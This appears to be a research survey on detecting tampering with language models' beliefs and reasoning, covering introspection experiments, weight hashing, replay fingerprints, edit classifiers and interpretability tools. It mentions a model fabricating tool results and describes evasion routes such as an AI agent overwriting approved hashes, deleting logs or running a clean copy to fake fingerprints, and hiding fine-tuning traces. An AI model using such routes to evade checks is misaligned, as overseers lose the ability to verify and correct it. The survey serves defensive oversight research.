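Detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept seem to be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6 to 53.9 percent of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1.3 to 13.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

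"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3 percent of Llama's. Wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. On this view, they get the right answer mainly because steering makes them more likely to output the injected word.

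Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the content. When Qwen chose from a list of nine concepts, its predictions carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the right one. Qwen almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this test doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives them some support, since it found that detection and naming depend on largely different parts of Gemma.

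Someone relying on the model to catch a false belief needs it to identify the change correctly, as well as detect it. A model that detects something odd but wrongly attributes it to an apple has no reason to recheck the factors of 8633.

### Does "yes" mean that the model detected anything?

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the steered model whether it detected an injected thought, and also asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" For each question they calculated

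Δ = (score for "yes" − score for "no") with injection − (score for "yes" − score for "no") without it.

Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the results for the two kinds of question were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. In this small model, the apparent detection was entirely a bias towards answering "yes".

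The same bias doesn't explain the results in larger models. Lindsey ran similar controls on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model, injections changed the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. But answers to questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, versus up to 39.1 for the question about injection. Lederman and Mahowald found that, in 29 percent of coherent answers at one setting, a steered Qwen3 235B claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The model reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, but some of those reports probably came from a readiness to agree with strange suggestions.

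Hahami and colleagues then designed a test that the model couldn't pass by always saying "yes". They injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At the best layer and strength, Llama 8B chose correctly about 88 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. That figure overstates how well the model usually did, because in a ten-sentence version it averaged only 16.8 percent across all the settings, against 10 percent by chance. Training on this task raised the average for the 1-billion-weight Llama from 9.6 to 60.6 percent.

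### The "Reality Check"

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*. In an ordinary injection experiment, something is unusual only in the trials where someone edited the activations, so a model could answer correctly by noticing that something is odd, without recognizing it as an edit.

They therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both passed the ordinary two-way test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

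Singh and colleagues also re-examined a claim that models can report the strength of their own beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had shown Llama and Gemma examples of how strongly a true and a false answer appeared in their activations, and the models learned to predict this for new cases. A simple classifier that saw only the names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", did as well or better. For Gemma, the classifier predicted the strength of the true answer correctly 57 percent of the time, and Gemma itself did so 48 percent of the time. The models may therefore have relied on something like how common each name is, without examining their beliefs.

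Passing the three-way test wouldn't prove introspection in a strong sense either. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. Such a rule could detect many edits without representing anything about the model's thoughts.

### Which claims survive?

There is good evidence that some models respond to an injection with more than a general bias towards "yes". It comes from control questions in larger models and from tests that ask where the injection was. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds a test in which three models with 4 to 12 billion weights located an injection among ten positions at better than the 10 percent chance rate. When the concept's name was in the text instead of injected, the models rarely chose that position, so they weren't just looking for an odd word.

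The evidence that models can identify what was injected is much weaker, although training can improve this ability. There is little evidence that models without this training can distinguish an edit to their activations from a strange prompt. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes combining the controls in one measurement, since earlier studies used only some of them.

A general sense that something is odd could still help to catch tampering, even if it doesn't identify the cause. But these experiments injected concepts unrelated to the conversation, such as bread when the question was about injected thoughts. A model factoring 8633 would normally represent numbers like 79 and 107, so an edit that adds them may not seem odd to it.

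Edits to the weights are even harder to notice in this way. An injection changes some activations and leaves the rest of the model as it was, but a weight edit is present from the start of every conversation, so the model has no earlier state to compare with unless someone provides one.

### Changing what the model has written

An editor can also alter the text as the model writes it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open models simple factual questions and replaced every "the" in their answers with another word, such as "canoe" or "hammock". The models continued from the altered text without being told about the change or asked to look for one.

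Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 percent of the answers noted that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1 percent said that a word had been substituted. Between 62 and 97 percent became incoherent, repeated themselves or kept returning to the odd word, though many still contained the right answer. One Gemma model, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself. A Qwen model whose answer contained "rowboat" apologised and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" This invented explanation treated "rowboat" as the model's own word, as Claude's explanation did with "bread".

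Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. In the eight tokens after a substitution, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an undisturbed answer. At the largest increase, the tokens were typically about 1.7 times less probable. The strange word affected every model's predictions, but any strange text would do that, so the increase isn't evidence that the models recognised tampering.

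A warning might make a reasoning model slightly better at noticing changes to its reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They altered the written reasoning in half of the trials and asked the models whether anyone had changed it, so guessing would be right half the time. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. With one, they usually did only slightly better, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

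Napa and colleagues also told the models that someone had changed one step and asked them to find it. On one set of questions, these were the results:

| Change to the reasoning | Correctly located |
|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest | 42.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model |
| Deleting a step | Low single digits |
| Paraphrasing a step | Low single digits |

The models easily found the irrelevant sentence because it had nothing to do with the problem. When the researchers instead added a sentence that was on topic but didn't follow from the previous step, the models' accuracy at detecting a change fell well below chance. A false line such as "79 × 107 = 8633" is also on topic and looks like any other line of working.

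The models were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. Their successes came from reading carefully. In one case, Qwen noticed that the calculation in the reasoning gave a value of −1, but the chosen option gave it as 1. Anyone with the same text could have found that contradiction. This kind of rechecking is the method that applies most directly to factoring.

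### Rechecking the factors of 8633

Multiplying 79 by 107 gives 8453 whether or not the model can sense anything about its activations. This exposes the false belief even if the editor left no detectable trace. But a wrong product shows only that the belief is false, and a right one doesn't show that the model calculated it:

| What happened | Would multiplying the factors reveal a problem? | Could introspection reveal the edit? |
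|---|---|---|
| Someone planted 79 × 107 | Yes | In principle |
| The model miscalculated and wrote 79 × 107 | Yes | There is no edit to find |
| Someone planted 89 × 97 as the result of a calculation that never happened | No | In principle |
| Someone planted 79 × 107 and also changes the output of each check to 8633 | No | In principle |

Rechecking also shows the model which belief to reject. If it gets 8453, it can factor 8633 again, whereas Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that a model can detect steering and still give the wrong answer. The model still has to accept the calculation rather than explain it away, as Slocum and colleagues' models sometimes did with contrary facts.

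The check has to happen in the first place. Suppose a model uses the stored factors n times and rechecks them each time with probability r. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one check is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r, the chance that the model checks on any one use, is 5 percent, the model has a 64 percent chance of checking at least once in 20 uses and a 95 percent chance in 60. If an editor lowers r to 0.5 percent, the chance over 20 uses falls to about 10 percent. Steering the model towards "right", as Yang and Jia did, might lower r in this way. If software forced a check at fixed intervals, checking would no longer depend on the model choosing to do it.

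The result of the check also has to stay unaltered. If the model writes "7900 + 553 = 8453" and an editor changes the last number to 8633, the sum on that line is wrong, and a second look would reveal it. An editor who planted the false factors once and then lost access can't interfere with a later check, but one who can still write to the model's memory can change each new result before the model uses it. A calculator doesn't solve this by itself, because its answer enters the same context that the editor can alter. If the editor has lasting access to everything, the model can't be sure of any result, much like the idealised agents that Orseau and Ring studied.

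## Can an outside observer detect the change?

An outside observer can run checks on a separate machine, where an editor who controls the model's memory can't interfere with them. How well these checks work depends mainly on whether the observer has a trusted record of the weights, or of the inputs and states, from before any tampering.

### Comparing the weights

The simplest check is to hash the weights file, which doesn't require knowing what any of the weights represent. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the fingerprint's bits. An observer who recorded the hash of gpt-oss-120b's weights on the day of its release can compute it again later and compare the two. A ROME edit to a single fact would change the hash, and so would a harmless change to one weight.

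The hash covers only the file, so it misses an edit to weights that the software has already loaded. Hardware attestation partly addresses this problem. When a server starts, a security component hashes the software and data that the server loads, then signs the result with a secret key that the server's operator can't extract. A remote observer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. A match proves that the server loaded the expected software and data, but not that they stayed unchanged. If the approved software includes a steering function, attestation will succeed even while someone uses that function to steer the model.

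An observer who has both the original and edited weights, and not just a hash, can subtract one from the other. In the two-number example of ROME, the original matrix was the identity and the edited one had rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The difference has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which is the column (−1, 1) multiplied by the row (1, 0). The row is the key of the edited subject, and the column is the change to its output. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) reports that an attacker can reconstruct the content of an edit from the change in the weights. This is a privacy risk when the edit was meant to delete personal data, but it would help an auditor confirm that an update does only what its makers claim. The paper suggests that policymakers consider making "edit auditability" a standard requirement.

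### Replaying a conversation

Hashing the weights can't reveal a change to the activations, the cache or the context. To check these, the observer can feed the logged inputs to a clean copy of the model and compare the results with the original run. The main practical difficulty is that two runs can differ even when nothing has been tampered with.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Then (8630 + 4) + 4 gives 8630, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, while 8630 + (4 + 4) gives 8640. GPUs add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the most likely token was always chosen. A difference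 in the last digit changes the whole hash, so hashing the activations is useless in most real services. Special software can make every run identical on fixed hardware, which lets the observer check for exact equality, but many services use a mixture of machines.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a provider did the calculation correctly, but they are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one such system would need about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

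Their own method is a fingerprint that tolerates rounding. Every 32 tokens, the provider's software picks out the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Rounding mostly disturbs small values, so the largest ones should be nearly the same on any machine. The software then finds a polynomial that passes through 128 points, with each activation's position as x and its value as y, and stores the coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the activations for those tokens.

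The observer runs the logged text through a clean copy of the model and counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, which is the power of two in a number's stored form. A count above 38 fails the check. In honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, the count never exceeded 28. It was at least 67 when Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 when they used a different model. The observer can't tell from a failed check what changed, because a false fact, a hidden advertisement and a different model can all cause a failure.

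Ong and colleagues say that minor prompt changes and slight further training are much harder to detect. An edit to a model's belief about the factors of 8633 is meant to change almost nothing else, so it would probably go undetected unless the logged conversation involved that number.

### Did the model write this line?

Karvonen and colleagues check the text itself. The random numbers that help to decide each token come from a seed, and anyone with the same seed can generate them again. In the common sampling method that they study, the software calculates

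zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

for every token i, where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is a setting that controls how random the text is, and gᵢ is the random number. It then chooses the token with the highest z. The observer repeats this with a clean copy and measures the gap between the highest z and the z of the token in the log.

Suppose a log contains "The factors of 8633 are 79". At the last step, the clean copy gives "89" a score of 12 and "79" a score of 5, the random numbers are 0.4 and 1.1 respectively, and T is 1. The clean copy would have written "89", because its z is 12 + 0.4 = 12.4, while z for "79" is 5 + 1.1 = 6.1. The gap is 6.3. In an honest run, over 98 percent of tokens match exactly and have a gap of zero, and the gap for the rest is usually small.

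Replaying the reasoning on a clean copy of the model with the same seed can sometimes distinguish tampering from a mistake, even when the text is identical. If the model miscalculated and wrote "79 × 107 = 8633", the replay should produce the same error. If someone else inserted the line, the clean copy would usually write something different at that point. The result is less clear if the model gave 79 and 89 similar probabilities, because rounding alone could then change which one it writes.

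An activation fingerprint may miss an inserted line. If the provider calculates the fingerprint after the insertion, both the provider and the observer process the same altered text, and the fingerprints match. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows that the model could have had those activations while processing the text, but not that the model wrote it.

They tested their method on faulty configurations, not on edited facts. Rounding the weights to 4 bits was almost perfectly distinguishable from an honest run within 300 tokens. Rounding the cached keys and values to 8 bits usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because the faulty model still wrote the expected token most of the time. A second method compares activations after compressing them with a random projection,

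d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖,

where a is the provider's activation vector, â is the observer's, and P is a matrix that reduces thousands of numbers to a few. It detected the 4-bit weights within two tokens and the 8-bit cache within about four to 20, depending on the model.

Faults like these affect every token, so averaging over many tokens makes them easier to detect. A false fact may affect only one or two. In a log of 1,000 tokens, a single gap of 6.3 raises the average by only 0.0063, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise. Karvonen and colleagues also cap very large gaps to reduce the influence of outliers, but a cap would also shrink the gap that reveals an edited fact. They found that a looser cap works better for rare bugs, and someone looking for an edited fact should probably examine the largest gaps one by one.

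Newer methods set the tolerance in other ways or assume a cleverer attacker. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares each run with an ideal calculation at full precision. Honest rounding errors follow a stable pattern around that ideal, which makes a substituted model easy to spot. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers an attacker who changes the weights, activations or prompt to get a different answer while keeping the last layer almost the same. A fingerprint of only the last layer, like the one in *TOPLOC*, is weakest against this attacker.

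The next table compares the two checks for an observer with a clean copy of the weights and a log of the conversation.

| What the editor did | Does the hash of the weights file change? | Does a replay differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the weights file | Yes | Only where the edit affects the logged conversation |
| Edited the weights after loading | No | Only where the edit affects the logged conversation |
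| Steered the model or overwrote its cache | No | Yes, if the effect is larger than ordinary rounding |
| Inserted a line into the model's reasoning | No | Usually, if the log includes the random seed |
| Added a false line to the notes file | No | No, if the log contains the altered notes |

### Where a clean copy stops helping

These comparisons work best for a system that isn't supposed to change. Every legitimate training run changes the hash of the weights, and an assistant that keeps notes may change its notes several times a day. The observer then needs a signed record of each approved change, and has to judge whether the approval was justified. For a system like SEAL, which learns from material it writes itself, the observer could repeat each training step from the saved documents and settings, then compare the resulting copy with the original. But if the documents falsely claimed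 that 8633 = 79 × 107, the copy would learn the same false belief, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

Logs may also be missing or incomplete, partly because storing activations takes a lot of space. Ong and colleagues calculate that the last-layer activations for 100,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, from a model with 70 billion weights, would take 6.7 terabytes. Their fingerprints would need about 3.3 gigabytes, but the provider has to record them during the original run. The log must also include the random seed, any tool results, and the written reasoning that applications often remove between turns.

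The worst case is a checker that the system can alter. An AI agent with access to the list of approved hashes can replace the old hash with the new one. If it can edit the log, it can delete the conversation in which the change happened. It could also keep a clean copy of itself to produce correct fingerprints while the edited copy does the work. Karvonen and colleagues note that this trick doesn't help a provider who runs a cheaper model to save money, because the provider must also run the expensive model to calculate the right fingerprints. But someone who wants to plant a false belief may be willing to pay to run both copies.

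The checker should therefore run on a machine that the system can't write to, keep a log that allows additions but no changes, and choose at random which conversations to replay. These are ordinary security measures, and their effectiveness doesn't depend on how capable the system is unless it finds a way to break into the checker's machine.

### Recognising an edited fact without a clean copy

Someone who downloads a model from a public website may have no unedited copy of it. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues sought a classifier for this situation that decides whether a fact the model produces came from its original training or from an edit.

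The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN), using facts from two datasets, and kept only the edits that worked. MEND and MALMEN train a second network to predict the change to the weights. For each fact, the researchers gave the model a rephrased question and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, along with the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They then trained a simple classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited.

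The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of edits the classifier catches). Guessing would score about 50. In the harder test, the classifier had to find edits from a different dataset in a further-trained version of the model.

| Editing method | Same model and dataset | Further-trained model, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
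| ROME | 91 to 98 | 83 to 91 |
| MEMIT | 74 to 89 | 70 to 77 |
| MEND | 54 to 81 | Not tested |
| MALMEN | 62 to 76 | 7 to 64 |

The classifier works largely because ROME and MEMIT make a model unusually sure of the new fact, as Holmov and colleagues also found. In several cases, a classifier that used only the probabilities did about as well as, or better than, one that also used the activations.

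Overconfidence is a less reliable clue in arithmetic. A model that can factor 8633 should be very sure that 89 × 97 = 8633, and a classifier trained on facts about people and places might mistake that confidence for a sign of an edit. No one appears to have tested these classifiers on calculations. The classifiers also don't check whether a fact is true, so they would label an error from the model's original training as unedited and a later correction as edited.

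All of these results assume the observer knows which editing method the attacker used. The researchers didn't test whether a classifier trained on one method works on another. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) trained a similar detector and again found ROME and MEMIT edits easy to catch, but reports that such detectors need training for each method and don't work well on unfamiliar ones. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose the method.

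### One edited fact in 10,000

Even a far better detector would have trouble searching a whole model for one edit. Suppose it catches 99 percent of edited facts and raises a false alarm on only 1 percent of the others. An observer uses it on 10,000 facts, one of which someone has edited. The detector will probably catch that one, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 genuine facts. The chance that any given alarm is correct is

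(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

A classifier that scores well on a balanced test set can still be wrong most of the times it flags a fact as edited, if edits are rare. The best classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?* had a precision of 98.6 percent and a recall of 97.4 percent. If half of its test facts were edited, it wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of the unedited ones. At that error rate, if only one fact in 10,000 were edited, about 0.7 percent of the facts it flagged would be edited.

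The calculation changes considerably if the observer already suspects that someone edited the model's belief about a particular fact. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone edited its belief about 8633, an alarm from the 99 percent detector raises that chance to about 92 percent.

A second test can also remove false alarms, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Two classifiers that both look for overconfidence would often be wrong together. For factorisations, multiplying each flagged pair of factors is an excellent second test. Multiplication is so fast that a computer could check all 10,000 factorisations from the start, without a detector. The detector is more useful for facts that someone would have to look up, though they would then have to look up the 100 false alarms too.

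### Reading an edit from the weights

A fact-by-fact search also works only if the edited fact is on the observer's list. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a method, EditScope, that works from the edited weight matrix instead. The researchers trained a model on 600 different edits. For each one, they swapped in the edited matrix, gave the model the same five meaningless, invented tokens as input, and adjusted the other weights in one layer so that the model would produce the edit's new answer. Given a matrix with a ROME edit it had not seen in training, the adjusted model produced the new answer 91 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the model. If someone had edited the model's belief about the factors of 8633, the output might be "79", and the observer would then know what to look for.

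The method almost completely failed on AlphaEdit, with less than 3 percent accuracy, probably because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less prominent in the weights. The 600 training edits also all started from the same clean weights, but an observer who has only the tampered model would have to make training edits on top of the unknown edit. The experiments didn't include that case.

The same researchers found a way to remove an edit that needs neither training nor clean weights. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces,

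W′ = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

where each σᵢ measures the size of one piece. Since ROME makes its new fact so prominent, the edit often ends up in the largest pieces, and deleting those can remove it. Suppose the original matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an edit changes the first row to (10, 0). The two pieces now have sizes 10 and 1. Deleting the larger one removes the edit, but it also removes the original 1. In a real matrix with thousands of pieces, losing a few does little harm.

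Deleting up to 15 pieces restored the original next token for about 94 percent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80 percent in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 percent in Qwen2.5. AlphaEdit edits were again harder to reverse. The best results for them required deleting 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, and an observer who didn't know the original answers would have trouble choosing these numbers.

The researchers could also use this method to tell whether a matrix had been edited. They deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same ordinary text. For GPT-J, the average was 1.37 with the original weights and 2.46 after an edit. For Llama 3, a newer model, the averages were closer, at 1.36 and 1.84. A simpler sign of an edit is that the matrix's rows point in unusually similar directions. This was very clear in the two GPT models but absent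 in Llama 3. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for either sign.

An observer could also split the question into tokens in an unusual way. Software normally splits a given text in one particular way. If a model usually receives 8633 as "863" and "3", for example, the observer could supply "8" and "633" instead. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports that such changes can make an edited model give its old answer, and describes an attack that uses them to detect an edit and recover the earlier fact without the original model. A changed answer would be weaker evidence in arithmetic, because an unfamiliar split of the digits might itself make the model calculate badly.

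### Traces of fine-tuning

Most of these tools look for the concentrated changes that editing methods such as ROME make. Training on invented documents, the method that produced the deepest beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' tests, leaves a different kind of trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

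δⱼ = average of (h after − h before) at token j.

The differences were related to the training documents even though the texts were not about the same subjects. For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, translating δ into words gave "culinary" and "scientific". When the researchers steered that model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about a method for baking cakes.

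The researchers then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It could also ask each model and its original version five questions. GPT-5 identified at least the general subject for 91 percent of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right for only 30 percent of the models. For a model trained on documents about 79 × 107, the method might reveal that someone had trained it on factoring, but not which factorisation was false. That would still leave the observer with far fewer facts to check.

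The comparison calls for a clean copy of the original model, but an earlier version may be enough. Minder and colleagues also compared some of the fine-tuned models with the base versions from before chat training, and GPT-5 did about as well as it had with the originals. The base version is public for many open-weight models, but outsiders rarely have one for a closed commercial model.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. All the training documents share a subject, so the model can predict them slightly better by always representing that subject, even when reading something else. When the researchers replaced this part of the activations with its original value, the models got worse at predicting the training documents. Two of the three models they tested this way also got better at predicting ordinary web text.

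Mixing ordinary text into the training documents removes most of the trace. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, adding one web text for every ten invented documents weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing sometimes weakened the false belief too, especially in the Llama model. But Slocum and colleagues' models kept their false beliefs even when trained on an equal mix of invented documents and web pages. So an editor who copied their method could probably keep the belief and hide most of the trace, even from an observer who has the original model.

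## What would interpretability have to show?

The detectors described so far look for side effects of an edit, such as unusual confidence in a fact. Interpretability researchers want something more direct: to read what a model represents and work out how it got there. Suppose an observer wants to conclude from a model's internals alone that its belief about 8633 is sound. That would take four findings, each harder to establish than the one before:

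1. The model represents 8633 as 89 × 97.
2. This representation drives the model's answers and actions.
3. The factors came from a valid computation and not from an edit.
4. No other part of the model holds a conflicting belief.

### Does the model represent 89 × 97?

The simplest tool is a probe. An observer could run the model on thousands of numbers, train a probe to predict from the activations whether each is divisible by 89, and then apply it to 8633. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so this one would not reveal that the model also represents 79 as a factor. A probe can also pick up information that the model encodes but never uses, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out.

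The Jacobian lens from that paper, which translates an activation into a list of words, doesn't require researchers to choose a question in advance. The researchers argue that the directions for these words form a "global workspace", a small shared store that many parts of the network read from and write to. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the result of each step rose to the top of the list in order, first 21, then 42 a few layers later, and 49 in the last layers.

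Finding 89 and 97 in such a list would be good evidence that the model represents those numbers. But the list doesn't show how its entries are related, so 89 could be a factor of 8633 or the price of a ticket. If the numbers don't appear, the observer learns even less. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the workspace isn't involved in recalling simple facts, so a model that had memorised the factors might produce them without their appearing in the list.

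An activation-to-text decoder can express the whole relation in a sentence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two altered copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, giving ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

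fraction explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many examples. Their decoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true. When a text is about a historical dynasty, a decoder may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually got the theme right even when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. For 8633, the theme would be "the factors of a four-digit number", and 89 would be a detail.

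Attribution graphs take more work to interpret. For a single input, they break the model's activations into learned features and estimate how strongly each feature influenced other features and the output. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature might represent numbers divisible by 89, for example.

### Does the representation drive the answer?

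Researchers test whether a representation affects a model's behaviour by changing it and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. One prompt in the workspace paper was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this, swaps produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

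A related experiment shows why a successful probe isn't enough. For 90 prompts, the researchers built a probe for the hidden concept and split its direction into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The part inside accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the much larger part outside. Most of what a probe responds to may therefore have little influence on the answer.

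The researchers tried swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, but the number words worked badly. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them along directions that the lens doesn't identify. In a study of factorisation, a failed swap of 89 for 79 would leave both possibilities open.

Decoders allow a similar test in plain English. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the decoder's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a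 cat". An observer could replace the factors 89 and 97 with 79 and 107 in the same way, but only if the decoder had stated the original factors correctly.

An attribution graph is the best of these tools for tracing one particular answer, but it gives only estimates, which still need a test like the swaps above. Each graph also covers only one input, and a belief has to affect what the system does in many situations. The observer would therefore need separate graphs for a question about the factors, a program that uses them, and a question about the remainder when 8634 is divided by 89.

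### Did the factors come from a real calculation?

Suppose the model's activations contain a signal that means "I have checked that 8633 = 89 × 97", and the model relies on that signal. The observer wants to know whether the check took place.

If the model calculated the product within its layers, a graph might show it combining an estimate of the product's size with the product's last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does in addition. If the model copied the factors from a line of its earlier reasoning, the graph leads back to that line and stops. Checking whether the model itself wrote the line would then require replay.

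Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an observer who recorded the stream and every addition could find a vector inserted into the activations by subtraction, without interpreting anything. This method would not detect an edit to the weights, because the altered network computes the false answer itself. The graph would show the model looking up the factors in some layer, but a fact learned in training could look the same.

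Decoders sometimes reveal that a model made up a result. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it made up a result and didn't admit it. The decoder's descriptions of those passages included phrases such as "mock license records". However, the test's results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use it to compare decoders. The test also covers only results that the model itself made up. If an editor plants a result, the model may represent it as genuine.

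Another of their tests comes closer to provenance. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to identify the cause from the decoder's description alone. The judge's scores stopped improving after 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their improvements to the decoder raised them. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite a finding that several methods of reading activations, including these decoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

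If a note about 8633 looks suspicious, the observer should probably delete it and run the model again rather than try to read the note's influence from the activations. This would show whether the answer depended on the note, but not who wrote it.

Decoders can also report concepts that researchers have injected, but their reliability depends on which layers they read and how they were trained. Bazzani and Mossing injected concepts at layer 12 of Qwen. Their basic decoder, trained on layer 24, named the concepts more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18. A version that read many layers at once did better. Further training to reduce false claims made the decoder less sensitive to injections. That may be because an injected concept isn't in the text, so a judge comparing the description with the text would count a correct report as false.

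An observer with the original model could train a decoder on that model and then use it on a suspect copy. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this works on lightly fine-tuned copies with little loss in the fraction explained. A single false factorisation could still be in the part the decoder doesn't explain.

### Two ways to pass the same test

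The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, has studied a general form of this problem. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC asks whether an observer can always tell which of two mechanisms produced a given signal. The main example is a test for prime numbers.

The Fermat test for a number n takes a random base a, raises it to the power n, and finds the remainder after division by n. The number passes if the remainder is a:

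aⁿ ≡ a (mod n).

Every prime passes the test. For 8633 with base 2, the remainder is 5407, so 8633 fails. This proves that 8633 has factors without showing what they are.

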